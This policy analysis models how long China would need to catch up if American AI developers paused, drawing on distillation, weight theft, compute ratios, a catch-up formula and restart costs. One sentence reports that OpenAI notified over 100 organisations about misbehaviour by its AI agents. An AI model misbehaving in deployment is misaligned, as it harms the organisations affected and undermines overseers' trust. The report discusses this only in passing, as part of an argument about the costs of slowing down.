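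Moonshot could produce better evidence by training the same model twice, once with American outputs in its data and once without, though it has no reason to publish the result. War on the Rocks says that measuring how much distillation alone contributes to China's catch-up would be complex, because other things also help. A successful crackdown on distillation would be a natural experiment. If Chinese models then fell further behind every month, China's own research would be slower than America's, and a pause would provide more time than today's lag suggests. If the lag jumped once and then held steady, a pause would provide less.

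### How the source would run down

Distillation from models already on sale could continue during a pause and might get easier. The simplest pause the AI Futures Project proposes would make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. That would put far more capacity on the market, probably at lower prices, and some of the extra customers would be Chinese developers using false names.

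A pause that began now would also give Chinese developers time to learn from American models that they have barely begun to use. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to help K3 but could help later Chinese models, and the same is presumably true of Claude Fable 5.2, which came out only last month. Anthropic says Chinese developers also use American models as tools in their own research, and they would continue to do so for as long as they had access.

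The benefit of distillation would shrink as the gap closed, because a student model learns less from its teacher's answers once its own are nearly as good. The R1 experiment suggests that the student also ends up somewhat weaker than its teacher. Chhabra likewise says that distillation "doesn't take you right up to the frontier".

The leader could make the source run down faster by restricting access. Epoch AI notes that developers could withhold their strongest models or offer them only to chosen customers. This would work better in a pause than in normal times, because no stronger model would be on the way to replace the ones withheld. But it would cost the companies revenue when they had stopped improving their products, and Chinese developers would still have the text they had already collected. Kratsios has argued that abilities gained by distillation may not last as detection improves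 (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). That may be true of a developer's next model, but better detection would not remove abilities from its current one.

### Theft and the case for a pause spent on security

Theft, mainly of model weights or algorithms, could close the gap much faster than distillation or any of the legal routes. A state that steals the weights of a finished model has the leader's abilities as soon as it has enough chips to run it, but may not know how to build a better one. Stolen algorithms take months to turn into a model because the state has to train it, but they can improve every later model too. Both kinds of theft could include work the leader has never released, which distillation through public services cannot reach.

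In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer accused of taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reports. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argued early on that China had a clear path to competing in advanced AI unless American developers drastically improved their security. The AI Futures Project says American developers are still far from being able to keep out a determined state, and Parrack, citing RAND, adds that they are not on course to do so without help. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another country could take most of it overnight.

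One argument for pausing does not depend on AI being dangerous in itself. If the United States races ahead with poor security, China may get each new ability soon after American developers do. If the United States instead holds capabilities steady and puts the effort into security, there is less to steal in the meantime, and the AI Futures Project thinks the country could have a larger lead when AI surpasses human ability.

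In a hypothetical case, the leader is eight months ahead, and there is a 50% chance that somebody steals its best model and erases that lead. The expected lead is then four months. A pause that shortened the lead by two months would leave six, so it would increase the expected lead if better security cut the chance of theft to below a third. A pause that shortened the lead by four months could not increase the expected lead, because even perfect security would only preserve the remaining four months.

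A pause would also keep a stolen model valuable for longer. Normally, a stolen model loses its value quickly because the leader soon has a better one. During a pause, a thief who got the leader's best model in the first week would be level with the leader until the pause ended, and could build on the model the whole time. The security work would therefore have to be done before the pause or early in it.

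Developers may not have to stop training to improve security, since mostly different people do the two jobs. The argument that a pause would improve security is stronger if security measures slow research, for instance by limiting who can see the code or moving training to isolated computers. A company that expects its competitors to keep going will be reluctant to accept those delays, and a pause that applied to all of them would remove that reason to put security off.

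## Combining the inputs into a catch-up time

In August, the AI Futures Project judged that China, then four to eight months behind, would need about a year to catch up if the United States paused. Later work builds on this estimate. The group gives no calculation or range for it, and says it spent "the better part of a week" on the whole set of proposals. A year is one and a half to three times as long as the gap.

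The lead is better supported than the figure it must be multiplied by. The measured lags gave a central estimate of six months, and StanislavKrym gives a matching example in a reply on the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scores 162 on the ECI, and GPT-5.5 Pro first passed that score on April 23, exactly six months earlier.

### A formula for a holdout that slows down

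Gan turned the AI Futures Project's reasoning into a formula. Let one point be the progress the leader normally makes in a month, so that a six-month lag is a gap of six points. Each month the holdout gains

a + dG

points. Here a is the holdout's own research, G is the gap that remains, and d is the share of that gap that diffusion closes in a month. Since the leader has stopped, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed.

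The expression a + dG is the same as d × (G + a/d). The holdout therefore moves as if it were closing a fixed share d of its distance to a point that lies a/d beyond the leader. That distance is G + a/d at the start, and the holdout draws level with the leader when a/d of it is left. A distance that shrinks by a fixed share each month decays exponentially, which gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d

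where u = dG/a on the day of the halt, or how much the holdout gets from diffusion for each point it gets from its own research.

Suppose China keeps pace with the United States before the halt and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. It gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so d is 0.8/6, or 13.3%, and u is 4. The imaginary target lies 1.5 points beyond the leader. China catches up when its distance from that target falls from 7.5 points to 1.5, a fifth of the original distance. At 13.3% a month, that takes 12 months.

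A holdout that was keeping pace had a lag of G/(a + dG) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag removes everything except u:

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The table applies this to a six-month lag. The last column shows a harsher case, in which all diffusion ends on the day of the halt and the holdout has only its own research.

| Share of the holdout's progress from diffusion | u | Catch-up time | Catch-up time if diffusion ends at the halt |
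|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half | 1 | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 4 | About 12 months | 30 months |
| 90% | 9 | 15.4 months | 60 months |

The table implies that the estimated catch-up time would get shorter if new evidence showed that China depends on American work less than people thought, for example because distillation matters little. China's own research would have to be stronger to explain how it keeps up. But if the United States succeeded in cutting diffusion off, including by cracking down on distillation, the catch-up time would get longer, which would be good for a pause.

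Gan also calculates that cutting the holdout's own research by 10% adds about a tenth of the lag to the catch-up time, while cutting diffusion by 10% adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, each cut adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is instead eight months, the diffusion cut adds only 0.2 months and the research cut still adds about 0.6, so chip controls become the better use of effort.

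### Why the formula does not confirm the year

The 80% row gives a catch-up time of a year because Gan derived the 80% from that figure, so the match does not support the AI Futures Project's estimate. Gan fitted two unknowns, own research and diffusion, to two targets, which left no other data to test the result. Gan acknowledges this, calling the diffusion share "model-implied rather than directly measured".

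The formula is still useful for showing what someone must assume to accept a 12-month catch-up time. Gan gives the diffusion share required at lags of four, six and eight months. The table adds a nine-month lag, the top of Freedom Frequency's six-to-nine-month range, and uses the square-root rule to convert each share into a disadvantage in computing power.

| Lag | Diffusion share needed for a 12-month catch-up | Holdout's own research, as a share of the leader's normal pace | Disadvantage in computing power that would explain it |
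|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 6% | About 280 to 1 |
| 6 months | 80% | 20% | 24 to 1 |
| 8 months | 58% | 42% | 5.7 to 1 |
| 9 months | 45% | 55% | 3.4 to 1 |

A one-year catch-up time is quite plausible at the long end of the AI Futures Project's own range but very hard to believe at the short end, where it would mean that Chinese developers on their own advance at a seventeenth of the American pace. Nothing in the evidence on their chips, staff or published methods suggests they are that weak.

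### A check from computing power

Parrack roughly estimates that research goes 1.9 times as fast with 3.5 times the computing power, which allows a check that does not start from the year. By that estimate, China's own research would run at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the American pace. If China was still keeping up, the other 47% must have come from diffusion. That makes u equal to 0.9, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 8.1 months for a six-month lag.

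The earlier estimate of 11 months was based on the same inputs, plus the assumption that China would learn nothing more from American work after the halt. The eight-month estimate is three months shorter because China would keep learning from models and papers that already exist. Eight months is the more realistic of the two if American companies kept selling access to their models during the halt.

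The check is not very sensitive to the square-root rule, which matters because there is so little evidence for the rule. If research speed rose with computing power to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, the catch-up time would be 7.2 months, and at 0.7 it would be 9 months. Replacing the 3.5-to-one ratio with the national ratio of nine to one also has a moderate effect, raising the catch-up time to just under ten months.

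Two factors could move the estimate closer to a year. A Chinese developer may get less research out of each H100-equivalent, because its chips are of mixed makes and its engineers spend more time on faulty software. If it got 60% as much, the effective disadvantage would be 5.8 to one, almost exactly what the eight-month row requires. American developers may also have unpublished methods that make their experiments more productive, which a chip count would miss. Either factor would push the estimate up from eight months, but with a six-month lag, a 12-month estimate would require a disadvantage about seven times as large as Parrack's.

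### When research speeds up

The calculations so far have used a constant research speed for each side. In Gan's main scenario, research accelerates because computing power doubles every six months on both sides and because better models make better research assistants. With the same number of chips, research is ten times as fast at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom.

The help from better models turns out to matter little for catching up. A holdout passes through the same levels of capability as the leader did and gets the same help at each of them, so the effect cancels out. The growth in chips does not cancel, because the holdout does the work later, when it has more of them. Without diffusion, Gan finds

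catch-up time = (1/g) × ln(1 + (1 − e^(−g × lag)) / k)

where g is the monthly growth in research speed that comes from new chips, and k is the holdout's research speed as a fraction of the leader's at the same date and capability. With computing power doubling every six months and the square-root rule, g is ln 2/12, or about 5.8%. With a six-month lag and a k of 1, the formula gives the 4.4 months quoted earlier for a holdout with the leader's computing power.

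Most holdouts would be slower. Gan varies the mix of a holdout's own research and diffusion while keeping the lag at six months. The first column below shows the computing power needed for each research speed, calculated by squaring that speed.

| Computing power, as a share of the leader's | Own research speed, as a fraction of the leader's | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
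| 1.7% | 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 7% | 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 18% | 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | 0.71 | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 1.00 | None | 4.4 months |

The top row is Gan's main case, and it shows the problem with the 12-month figure more clearly than the constant-speed version did. For catch-up to take 12 months, China would have to do its own research as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Parrack's ratio implies that a Chinese developer has 29%. With that share, and with diffusion accounting for the rest of China's pace, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of 6.9 months.

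But China's stock of chips would probably not double every six months during a halt. If the United States enforced its export controls and China relied on its own factories, the stock would grow by about a quarter in the first year. At that growth rate, the same equations give a catch-up time of 8.0 months, almost the same as the simple formula gives. The simple formula, which assumes constant speed, is therefore a fair approximation for a halt with strict chip controls, but it slightly overestimates the catch-up time for a halt without them.

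Gan tests three ways to slow the holdout in the main case. Halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Cutting its own research speed by a quarter gives 13.5, and halving the rate of diffusion gives 14.9. Slowing diffusion looks most effective here largely because the main case attributes four fifths of China's progress to it.

China could also pool its chips, which in the AI Futures Project's scenario cuts the leading American project's advantage to between 1.5:1 and 2:1. If the ratio were 2:1 on the first day of a halt, the catch-up time would fall from 8.1 months to 6.5, and at 1.5:1 it would fall to 5.8. The actual reduction in a short halt would be smaller because pooling takes time.

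### Bending the assumptions

Gan's rule that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month simplifies the arithmetic, but China benefits from American AI in several ways that would not all fade together. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. They say the second part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, practice environments that Chinese developers buy, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models as research tools. They think distillation deserves the most attention because its effect may be large and it is relatively fixable.

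Distillation should help less as the two sides' models become equally good. Smuggled chips and purchased practice tasks are as useful when the gap is one month as when it is six, so they belong with the holdout's own research in the formula. If half of the American contribution is of this lasting kind, a holdout that seemed to need 12 months to catch up needs only 7.7.

The next table shows how this change and four others affect both candidate estimates. Every case starts from a six-month lag and uses the constant-speed formula.

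| Change to the assumptions | If 47% of progress comes from diffusion | If 80% does |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.1 months | 12.1 months |
| Half of the American help does not fade | 6.8 months | 7.7 months |
| The holdout keeps its old pace for three months before it begins to slow | 7.7 months | 11.2 months |
| Diffusion stops working one month short of the frontier | 8.7 months | 15.1 months |
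| The holdout's own research doubles in speed on the first day | 4.7 months | 8.2 months |
| Diffusion ends at the halt | 11.4 months | 30 months |

The three-month delay allows for models already in training when the leader stops, whose developers have learned from American work but not yet released the result. It has little effect on the estimates. The fourth row reflects evidence that a distilled model ends up somewhat weaker than its teacher, so the holdout must close the rest of the gap alone. This matters much more if the holdout's own research is weak. The longer estimate, based on 80%, is a more fragile basis for planning because it ranges from under 8 months to 30, while the estimate based on computing power stays between about 5 and 11 months.

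The formula also treats AI capability as a single quantity, but the measured lags suggest China would catch up at very different times in different fields. If the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1.35 everywhere, as the computing-power check implies, China would close a three-month lag on coding and agent tasks in about four months. Closing the six- to seven-month lag in cyberattack would take eight to nine and a half months, and closing the eight- to ten-month lag on private tests would take 11 to 13 and a half. China could change this order by moving staff and chips to the field it cared about most. A government worried about one ability should use the lag for that ability in the formula, and treat the result as an upper limit if China is likely to concentrate on it.

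Gan's scale is also limited as a guide to a halt that begins today, because it starts only once AI automates machine-learning engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts for roughly that milestone that range from 2027 to 2030. By then, both the lag and China's dependence on American models could be quite different.

### Theft and sudden gains

Stealing the leader's best weights would reduce G to zero at once, which no value of a or d can represent. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, as StanislavKrym notes in the same thread, China goes from six months behind to two after stealing an American model, and a shortage of computing power then slows its progress. China stays behind in that scenario only because the American developer keeps working, which it would not do during a halt.

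A rough way to account for theft is to estimate the chance that the lead lasts as long as the formula predicts. If the chance of a successful theft were 5% a month (an invented figure), a lead that would otherwise last eight months would last that long about two times in three, and a 12-month lead slightly more than half the time. Theft therefore reduces the longer estimates more.

Automated research could also invalidate the calculation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI progress as depending on growth in computing power and assumes there will be no software-only singularity, meaning a runaway improvement in AI that needs no additional chips. Its model is accurate only until one begins. The same is true of any estimate that China would catch up slowly because it is short of chips.

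For a halt, though, the danger depends on where the leader stops. If the leader's best models could not start a runaway process, the holdout's weaker models would not start one while catching up. A sudden gain during the catch-up becomes likely only if the leader halts very near the threshold for such a process, or if the holdout can use the leader's best models for its research. IFP reads the employees' letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, so a halt near the threshold is realistic. Doubling the holdout's research speed would cut the eight months to less than five.

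### A working estimate

For a full halt that began now, with American models still on sale and export controls enforced, about eight months is a better central estimate of the catch-up time than a year. It uses two measurable inputs, a six-month lag and a 3.5-fold difference in computing power. A one-year estimate requires Chinese research to be much weaker than one would expect from China's chips. The same method gives 5.4 months for a four-month lag and 10.8 months for an eight-month lag.

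A reasonable range for the catch-up time is five to 12 months if nobody steals the leader's weights. The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's, and it would be right if the true lag were about nine months, or if the lag were eight months and Chinese developers got noticeably less research out of each chip. Better evidence on what share of Chinese progress comes from American work would narrow the range more than another count of chips, because a twofold error in the national chip count would change the result by only a month or two.

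## What the paused country keeps and how fast it could restart

If China caught up during a pause, American developers would still own far more chips than Chinese developers, so they would probably pull ahead again after a restart. Regaining a six-month lead could take them less than a year or more than two. The time would depend largely on whether they could keep buying chips during the pause and on how fast Chinese research moves without American work to learn from.

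### What lasts and what decays

If a pause stops companies from improving their models but leaves the rest of their business alone, their chips will keep earning money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. In the slowed-down version, research gets 19% and customers get 51%. The company could then serve 2.7 times as much demand with the same chips, though probably at lower prices.

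That revenue would also cover the high salaries that, according to Freedom Frequency, help to draw researchers to American companies.

Companies would also keep their code, experimental results, half-trained models and finished but unreleased models. The AI Futures Project warns that a company facing a pause might generate a lot of training data beforehand, and that its engineers would still find cheaper ways to run models. A narrower rule would preserve more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) repeats Pachocki's caution that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining. Under such a limit, the teams that train models on graded tasks could continue as before.

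Practical skill would decay sooner. After a year without a huge training run, some of the engineers who know how to keep one running would have left, and the rest would be working with new chips whose faults they don't know.

A pause that also stopped chip purchases and construction would do far more damage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt data centre at about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. An owner could survive that, but loan interest would accumulate and some financing deals would collapse. Chip and memory makers would find other buyers. After the restart, a new data centre would take about two years to build, and even the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 months. A one-year stop could therefore leave American companies short of new capacity for two or three years.

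| At the restart | If only model improvement stopped | If chip purchases and construction stopped too |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Larger than before | No larger, and older |
| Data centres | New ones open on schedule | Half-built, some without financing |
| Suppliers | Still producing for American buyers | Committed to other customers |
| Research staff | Mostly on products and safety work | More departures, as companies stop growing |
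| Stored research | Intact | Intact |

Investors have so far tolerated a very mild slowdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced a two-week wait before using new models in research. The company also announced its six-week training delay that day. Neither measure cut sales or chip orders, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long halt.

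### The case that America can afford to slow down

Parrack, writing in October for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States can accept a cap on research computing power while companies keep deploying AI, a much milder measure than a full halt.

He doubts that a slowdown would delay development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its AI agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. This argument is plausible for a mild slowdown but doesn't support a full halt, which would cause a longer delay than the setbacks did.

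Parrack's main argument is that America's lead in chips would outlast its lead in models. If an American developer has 3.5 times a Chinese rival's computing power for research, and this makes its research 1.9 times as fast, it could match the rival's speed with 29% of the computing power it now uses for research. With 57%, it would have twice the rival's computing power and go about 1.4 times as fast. Parrack suggests something like this second option, with the rest going to safety and security.

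Larsen and Dean give the example of a harsher cut, in which a company reduces its research share from 64% to 19%. By the square-root rule, the company would keep about 54% of its speed. Parrack's figures imply that a Chinese developer working alone moves at 53% of the normal American pace, so the American advantage in speed would almost disappear, but China would not overtake.

Even with models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* made the same argument earlier, describing AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on a country's computing power. Parrack calls nine a minimum. If China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, it has half a unit left for deployment. If the United States has nine units and uses the same half unit for research, it has 8.5 left,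 or 17 times as much as China.

That calculation is a little generous. Parrack assumes each leading American developer would match China's research effort. If four did so, the United States would have seven units left, or 14 times as much as China. He also says each could do it with a small fraction of its own chips. But half of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China is 900,000, more than half of what Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. One company could match China with a small fraction of its chips only if China's research stayed divided among many developers.

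### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack lists three objections to his own case: China might pool its chips when the United States can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

CSIS makes the pooling objection with a comparison to nuclear deterrence, where a country doesn't need as many weapons as its rival. If China pooled its chips, the leading American project might have only 2 or 1.5 times as many as the leading Chinese one, which would make American research only 1.4 or 1.2 times as fast. American companies could in principle restore the 9:1 ratio, and a threefold advantage in speed, by pooling their chips too. But they are competitors with different shareholders, code and methods, and a badly managed merger in either country could be slower than the best of the merged companies.

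Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China or buy America time, partly because of smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where they are allowed to be. If the ratio between leading developers moved in proportion to Rhodium Group's national range of 6:1 to 12:1, it would be 2.3:1 to 4.7:1. If controls failed during a pause, the harm would be lasting, because China would keep the chips after the pause ended.

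The third objection is that the leader might not notice in time that it had fallen behind. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but the leader might not find out until the holdout used a hidden model. Going by Parrack's figures, the leader could probably recover from an accidental loss of its lead, unless the holdout did something irreversible while ahead.

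### Restarting from level

If the two sides are level when the leader restarts, and the leader then advances 1.9 times as fast as the holdout, its lead grows each month by 0.9 months of the holdout's own research. After 6.7 months, the leader is six months ahead by that measure. If it halted again, the holdout would need six months to catch up by its own research.

The lead would be smaller on benchmarks, because the leader covered the distance faster than the holdout can. The calendar lag would be just over three months after 6.7 months and would not reach six months until 12.7 months. In every row of the table below, restoring a six-month calendar lag takes six months longer than the figure in the last column.

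| Situation at the restart | Leader's speed compared with the holdout's | Months until the leader is six holdout-months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| China has pooled its chips, 1.5:1 | 1.2 | 27 |
| China has pooled its chips, 2:1 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Weak export controls, 2.3:1 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Parrack's ratio, 3.5:1 | 1.9 | 7 |
| Strict export controls, 4.7:1 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Parrack's ratio, with AI doing all the research | 3.5 | 2.4 |
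| Gan's main scenario | 7.6 | 0.9 |

These figures assume that the holdout learns nothing from the leader's new models. If the holdout learned from them as it did before the pause, the lead would grow more slowly as it widened. With 47% of China's earlier progress coming from diffusion, the leader would be ahead by three months of its own progress after about nine months, and by five after 23 months. Its lead would approach the old six months without reaching it. To recover their lead faster, American companies would have to limit Chinese access to what they built after the restart.

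A leader that restarted from behind could learn from its rival's models. China's best models are mostly open-weight, so American developers could download them, study them and train on their outputs, though Chinese developers might stop publishing their weights once they were ahead. Epoch AI notes that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the frontier later, and that would apply to whichever side was behind. Gan's model leaves out catch-up by the leader, since diffusion runs only from the leader to the holdout.

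### Why Gan's leader recovers so much faster

In Gan's main scenario, the holdout's own research runs at 0.13 of the leader's pace, so the leader's advantage grows each month by 6.6 months of the holdout's research, compared with 0.9 in Parrack's estimate. Parrack's figure comes from comparing chips, while Gan's follows from an assumed 12-month catch-up time, which requires a much weaker holdout. Once that holdout catches up, it can advance only through its own research, which is very slow.

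Parrack's ratio is therefore the safer basis for planning, and the choice matters a lot after a long pause. In Gan's 36-month example, the leader's computing power doubles six times during the pause. With 64 times the chips, the leader does research eight times as fast and makes what would have been 18 months of progress in 3.6 months.

The next table shows that example recalculated with Gan's equations. "Finishing" means reaching the top of Gan's capability scale, and the holdout gets no help from the leader after catching up.

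| Holdout's own research, compared with the leader's at the start | Holdout's chips | Leader's chips during the pause | Holdout finishes | Leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Double every six months | Double every six months | Month 48 | Month 40 |
| 0.13 | Double every six months | Stay the same | Month 48 | Month 54 |
| 0.53 | Double every six months | Double every six months | Month 28 | Month 40 |
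| 0.53 | Grow 25% a year | Double every six months | Month 52 | Month 40 |

With Parrack's ratio and equal growth in chips, China would finish eight months before the United States restarted. Strict chip controls would reverse that result. If the United States froze its chip purchases, it would lose the race even against Gan's very weak holdout, although that row assumes China doubles its chip stock every six months, far faster than its own factories could supply.

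### How long a restart takes

Before restarting, a developer would have to take chips back from customers, some of whom would have contracts. Engineers would then test the cluster and try out the training method at small scale. A new pretraining run might take three months, and the developer would still have to train the model on graded tasks and test its safety. A developer that had stopped in the middle of a run and kept a saved copy could resume much sooner. The first better model might therefore appear from a few weeks to half a year or more after the order to restart.

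If the leader takes three months to resume research after the holdout has drawn level, it restarts three holdout-months behind. Gaining a net 0.9 holdout-months each month, it then needs ten months to get six ahead, so the whole recovery takes 13 months instead of the seven it would take without the delay.

The leader can avoid this by restarting early. If China needs eight months to catch up and a restart takes three months to prepare, the leader has to order the restart by the end of the fifth month. China would still be behind by almost two months of American progress at that point, so officials would have to act while the lead still looked comfortable.

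Restart delay also weakens agreements in which both countries pause, because compliance depends partly on each side's ability to respond to cheating in time. In Gan's example, both countries are willing to keep such an agreement until month 18.9 if they can restart immediately. A one-month delay brings that date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9.

### Whether a government would restart

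A restart might be unpopular. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. But the poll was about AI development in general, while the United States was ahead, and news that China had caught up could change many minds.

Gan sets out when restarting makes sense for a government whose rival is advancing. It should restart if

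chance of surviving a race × strategic value recovered > extra development cost + extra risk of catastrophe × value of everything else the country would lose

With Gan's illustrative numbers, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the leader does better by restarting. Gan also considers a much more dangerous race, with an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting, and its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

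This is awkward for anyone who supports a pause because they think racing is extremely dangerous, since the same belief gives them a reason not to restart, at least until the pause has produced some useful safety work. Lifland would restart only if negotiations with China failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race, so the United States would use only part of its capacity to resume.

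### The danger of an abrupt restart

The chips that would let the leader recover quickly could also make AI advance dangerously fast. The AI Futures Project uses the term "dry tinder" for computing power that builds up without being used for research, which could set off a very fast takeoff when a pause ends. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a similar effect with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers and many had modems.

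The AI Futures Project worries about this less for a domestic pause, which it expects to last about a year, than for an international one, which could last much longer. But if American computing power grew at the recent worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, companies could restart after even a one-year pause with training runs 3.3 times as large as before. By the square-root rule, their research would be about 1.8 times as fast as when they stopped.

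Gan's model probably understates the danger of a fast restart. It assumes that the risk of training stronger models depends on how much capability they gain, regardless of speed, so a fast restart adds risk only by leaving less time for safety research as capabilities increase. The model omits the possibility that people would have too little time to notice a problem and respond.

Stopping chip purchases would make the restart less abrupt, but America would lose much of its ability to recover. A better compromise would be to let companies keep buying chips but limit how many they could use for research when they restarted. If its computing power grew 3.3-fold over a year, Larsen and Dean's example company could return to its old research speed by using 19% of that power for research instead of 64%. It could raise that share if China turned out to be closer than expected.

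## What pauses of different lengths would cost

If China needs about eight months to catch up, American models would still be ahead after a six-month pause but behind after a one-year pause. How much falling behind would matter depends mostly on whether American developers kept buying chips during the pause. Those who did could catch up within months of the end of a one-year pause, while those who stopped might need years.

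### Five lengths under three sets of inputs

The catch-up formula can be run with three sets of inputs:

- Pessimistic: China starts four months behind and catches up in 5.4 months. American companies stop buying chips. After six months China pools its own, which cuts the leading American developer's advantage from 3.5:1 to 2:1.
- Middle: China starts six months behind and catches up in 8.1 months. American companies buy as many chips each year as they did in 2026, about 35 million H100-equivalents.
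- Optimistic: China starts eight months behind, gets 60% as much research out of each chip, and catches up in 12 months. American companies buy chips as in the middle set.

The middle lag has some support from outside the benchmarks. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in October that the American lead was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

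All three sets start from national stocks of 50 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 4 million in China. Chinese factories add a million a year at first. Their output rises sharply around 2030 in the pessimistic and middle sets, but never in the optimistic set. Nobody steals the leader's weights in any set.

The deployed-model lead below is measured in months of progress at the American pace before the pause. Resumption capacity is the leader's research speed at the restart as a multiple of China's, followed by the time the leader would need to catch up if it was behind.

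| Pause | Measure | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Deployed-model lead | US ahead by 2.7 | US ahead by 4.7 | US ahead by 6.7 |
| | Compute lead | 12:1 | 13:1 | 13:1 |
| | Resumption capacity | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | Deployed-model lead | China ahead by 0.3 | US ahead by 1.2 | US ahead by 3.1 |
| | Compute lead | 11:1 | 15:1 | 15:1 |
| | Resumption capacity | 1.8, level in 1 month | 2.0 | 2.6 |
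| 1 year | Deployed-model lead | China ahead by 5 | China ahead by 2.3 | Level |
| | Compute lead | 10:1 | 17:1 | 17:1 |
| | Resumption capacity | 1.3, level in 2 years | 2.2, level in 3 months | 2.8 |
| 2 years | Deployed-model lead | China ahead by 15 | China ahead by 10 | China ahead by 6 |
| | Compute lead | 8:1 | 20:1 | 20:1 |
| | Resumption capacity | 1.2, level in 9 years | 2.4, level in 11 months | 3.0, level in 6 months |
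| 5 years | Deployed-model lead | China ahead by 69 | China ahead by 51 | China ahead by 26 |
| | Compute lead | 1.25:1 | 5.6:1 | 25:1 |
| | Resumption capacity | 0.4, never level | 1.3, level in 10 years | 3.4, level in 18 months |

The recovery times assume that the leader restarts immediately, that neither side copies the other afterwards, and that both keep the speeds they had on the day of the restart. They are useful for comparing cases, but these assumptions are too simple for them to be forecasts.

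### Where the answer turns

After a six-month pause, China would just have passed the American models if it had started four months behind, and would still be about five weeks behind if it had started six months behind. The difference matters less than it seems, because the United States could recover from the worse case in about a month.

A one-year pause would erase the leader's deployed-model lead in all three cases, and in the pessimistic and middle cases the leader would fall behind. This fits the AI Futures Project's judgement that domestic pacing can gain "at most a year or so". In the middle case, the leader would fall only slightly behind. If it began preparing to restart only when the pause ended, and needed three months to do so, it would catch up about nine months after the pause ended.

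Chip purchases begin to decide the outcome when a pause lasts two years. In the pessimistic case, the leader would need nine years to catch up because China pooled its chips and American companies had stopped buying them. If China pooled its chips but American companies had kept buying, the leader would need just under two years. If American companies had stopped buying but China had not pooled its chips, the leader would need just under three.

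In practice, a leader that found itself behind would start buying again, but it couldn't make up the missed purchases quickly. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. A long freeze on purchases would squander the existing advantage that Anthropic says the United States largely needs to avoid squandering.

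The outcome of a five-year pause depends most on whether Chinese chip production grows rapidly. If it does, the middle case leaves the leader only slightly faster than China and more than four years of progress behind. If American companies have also stopped buying chips, a single pooled Chinese project could have five times as many as the largest American developer, with the American stock still divided among competitors. These numbers are the least reliable in the table because they leave out any further help that AI gives to research, and few people expect AI to stop getting better at research for five years.

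In Gan's three-year halt, the holdout passes the frozen frontier, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. This is poor evidence that the United States would finish first, because the example assumes that the holdout is much weaker than Parrack's ratio implies and that American computing power doubles every six months throughout.

### Delays and waiting periods

A six-week halt by every American developer would shorten the American lead by 1.3 months in the middle case. Anthropic's delay to its next model is a much smaller step, even though it will last until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the delay.

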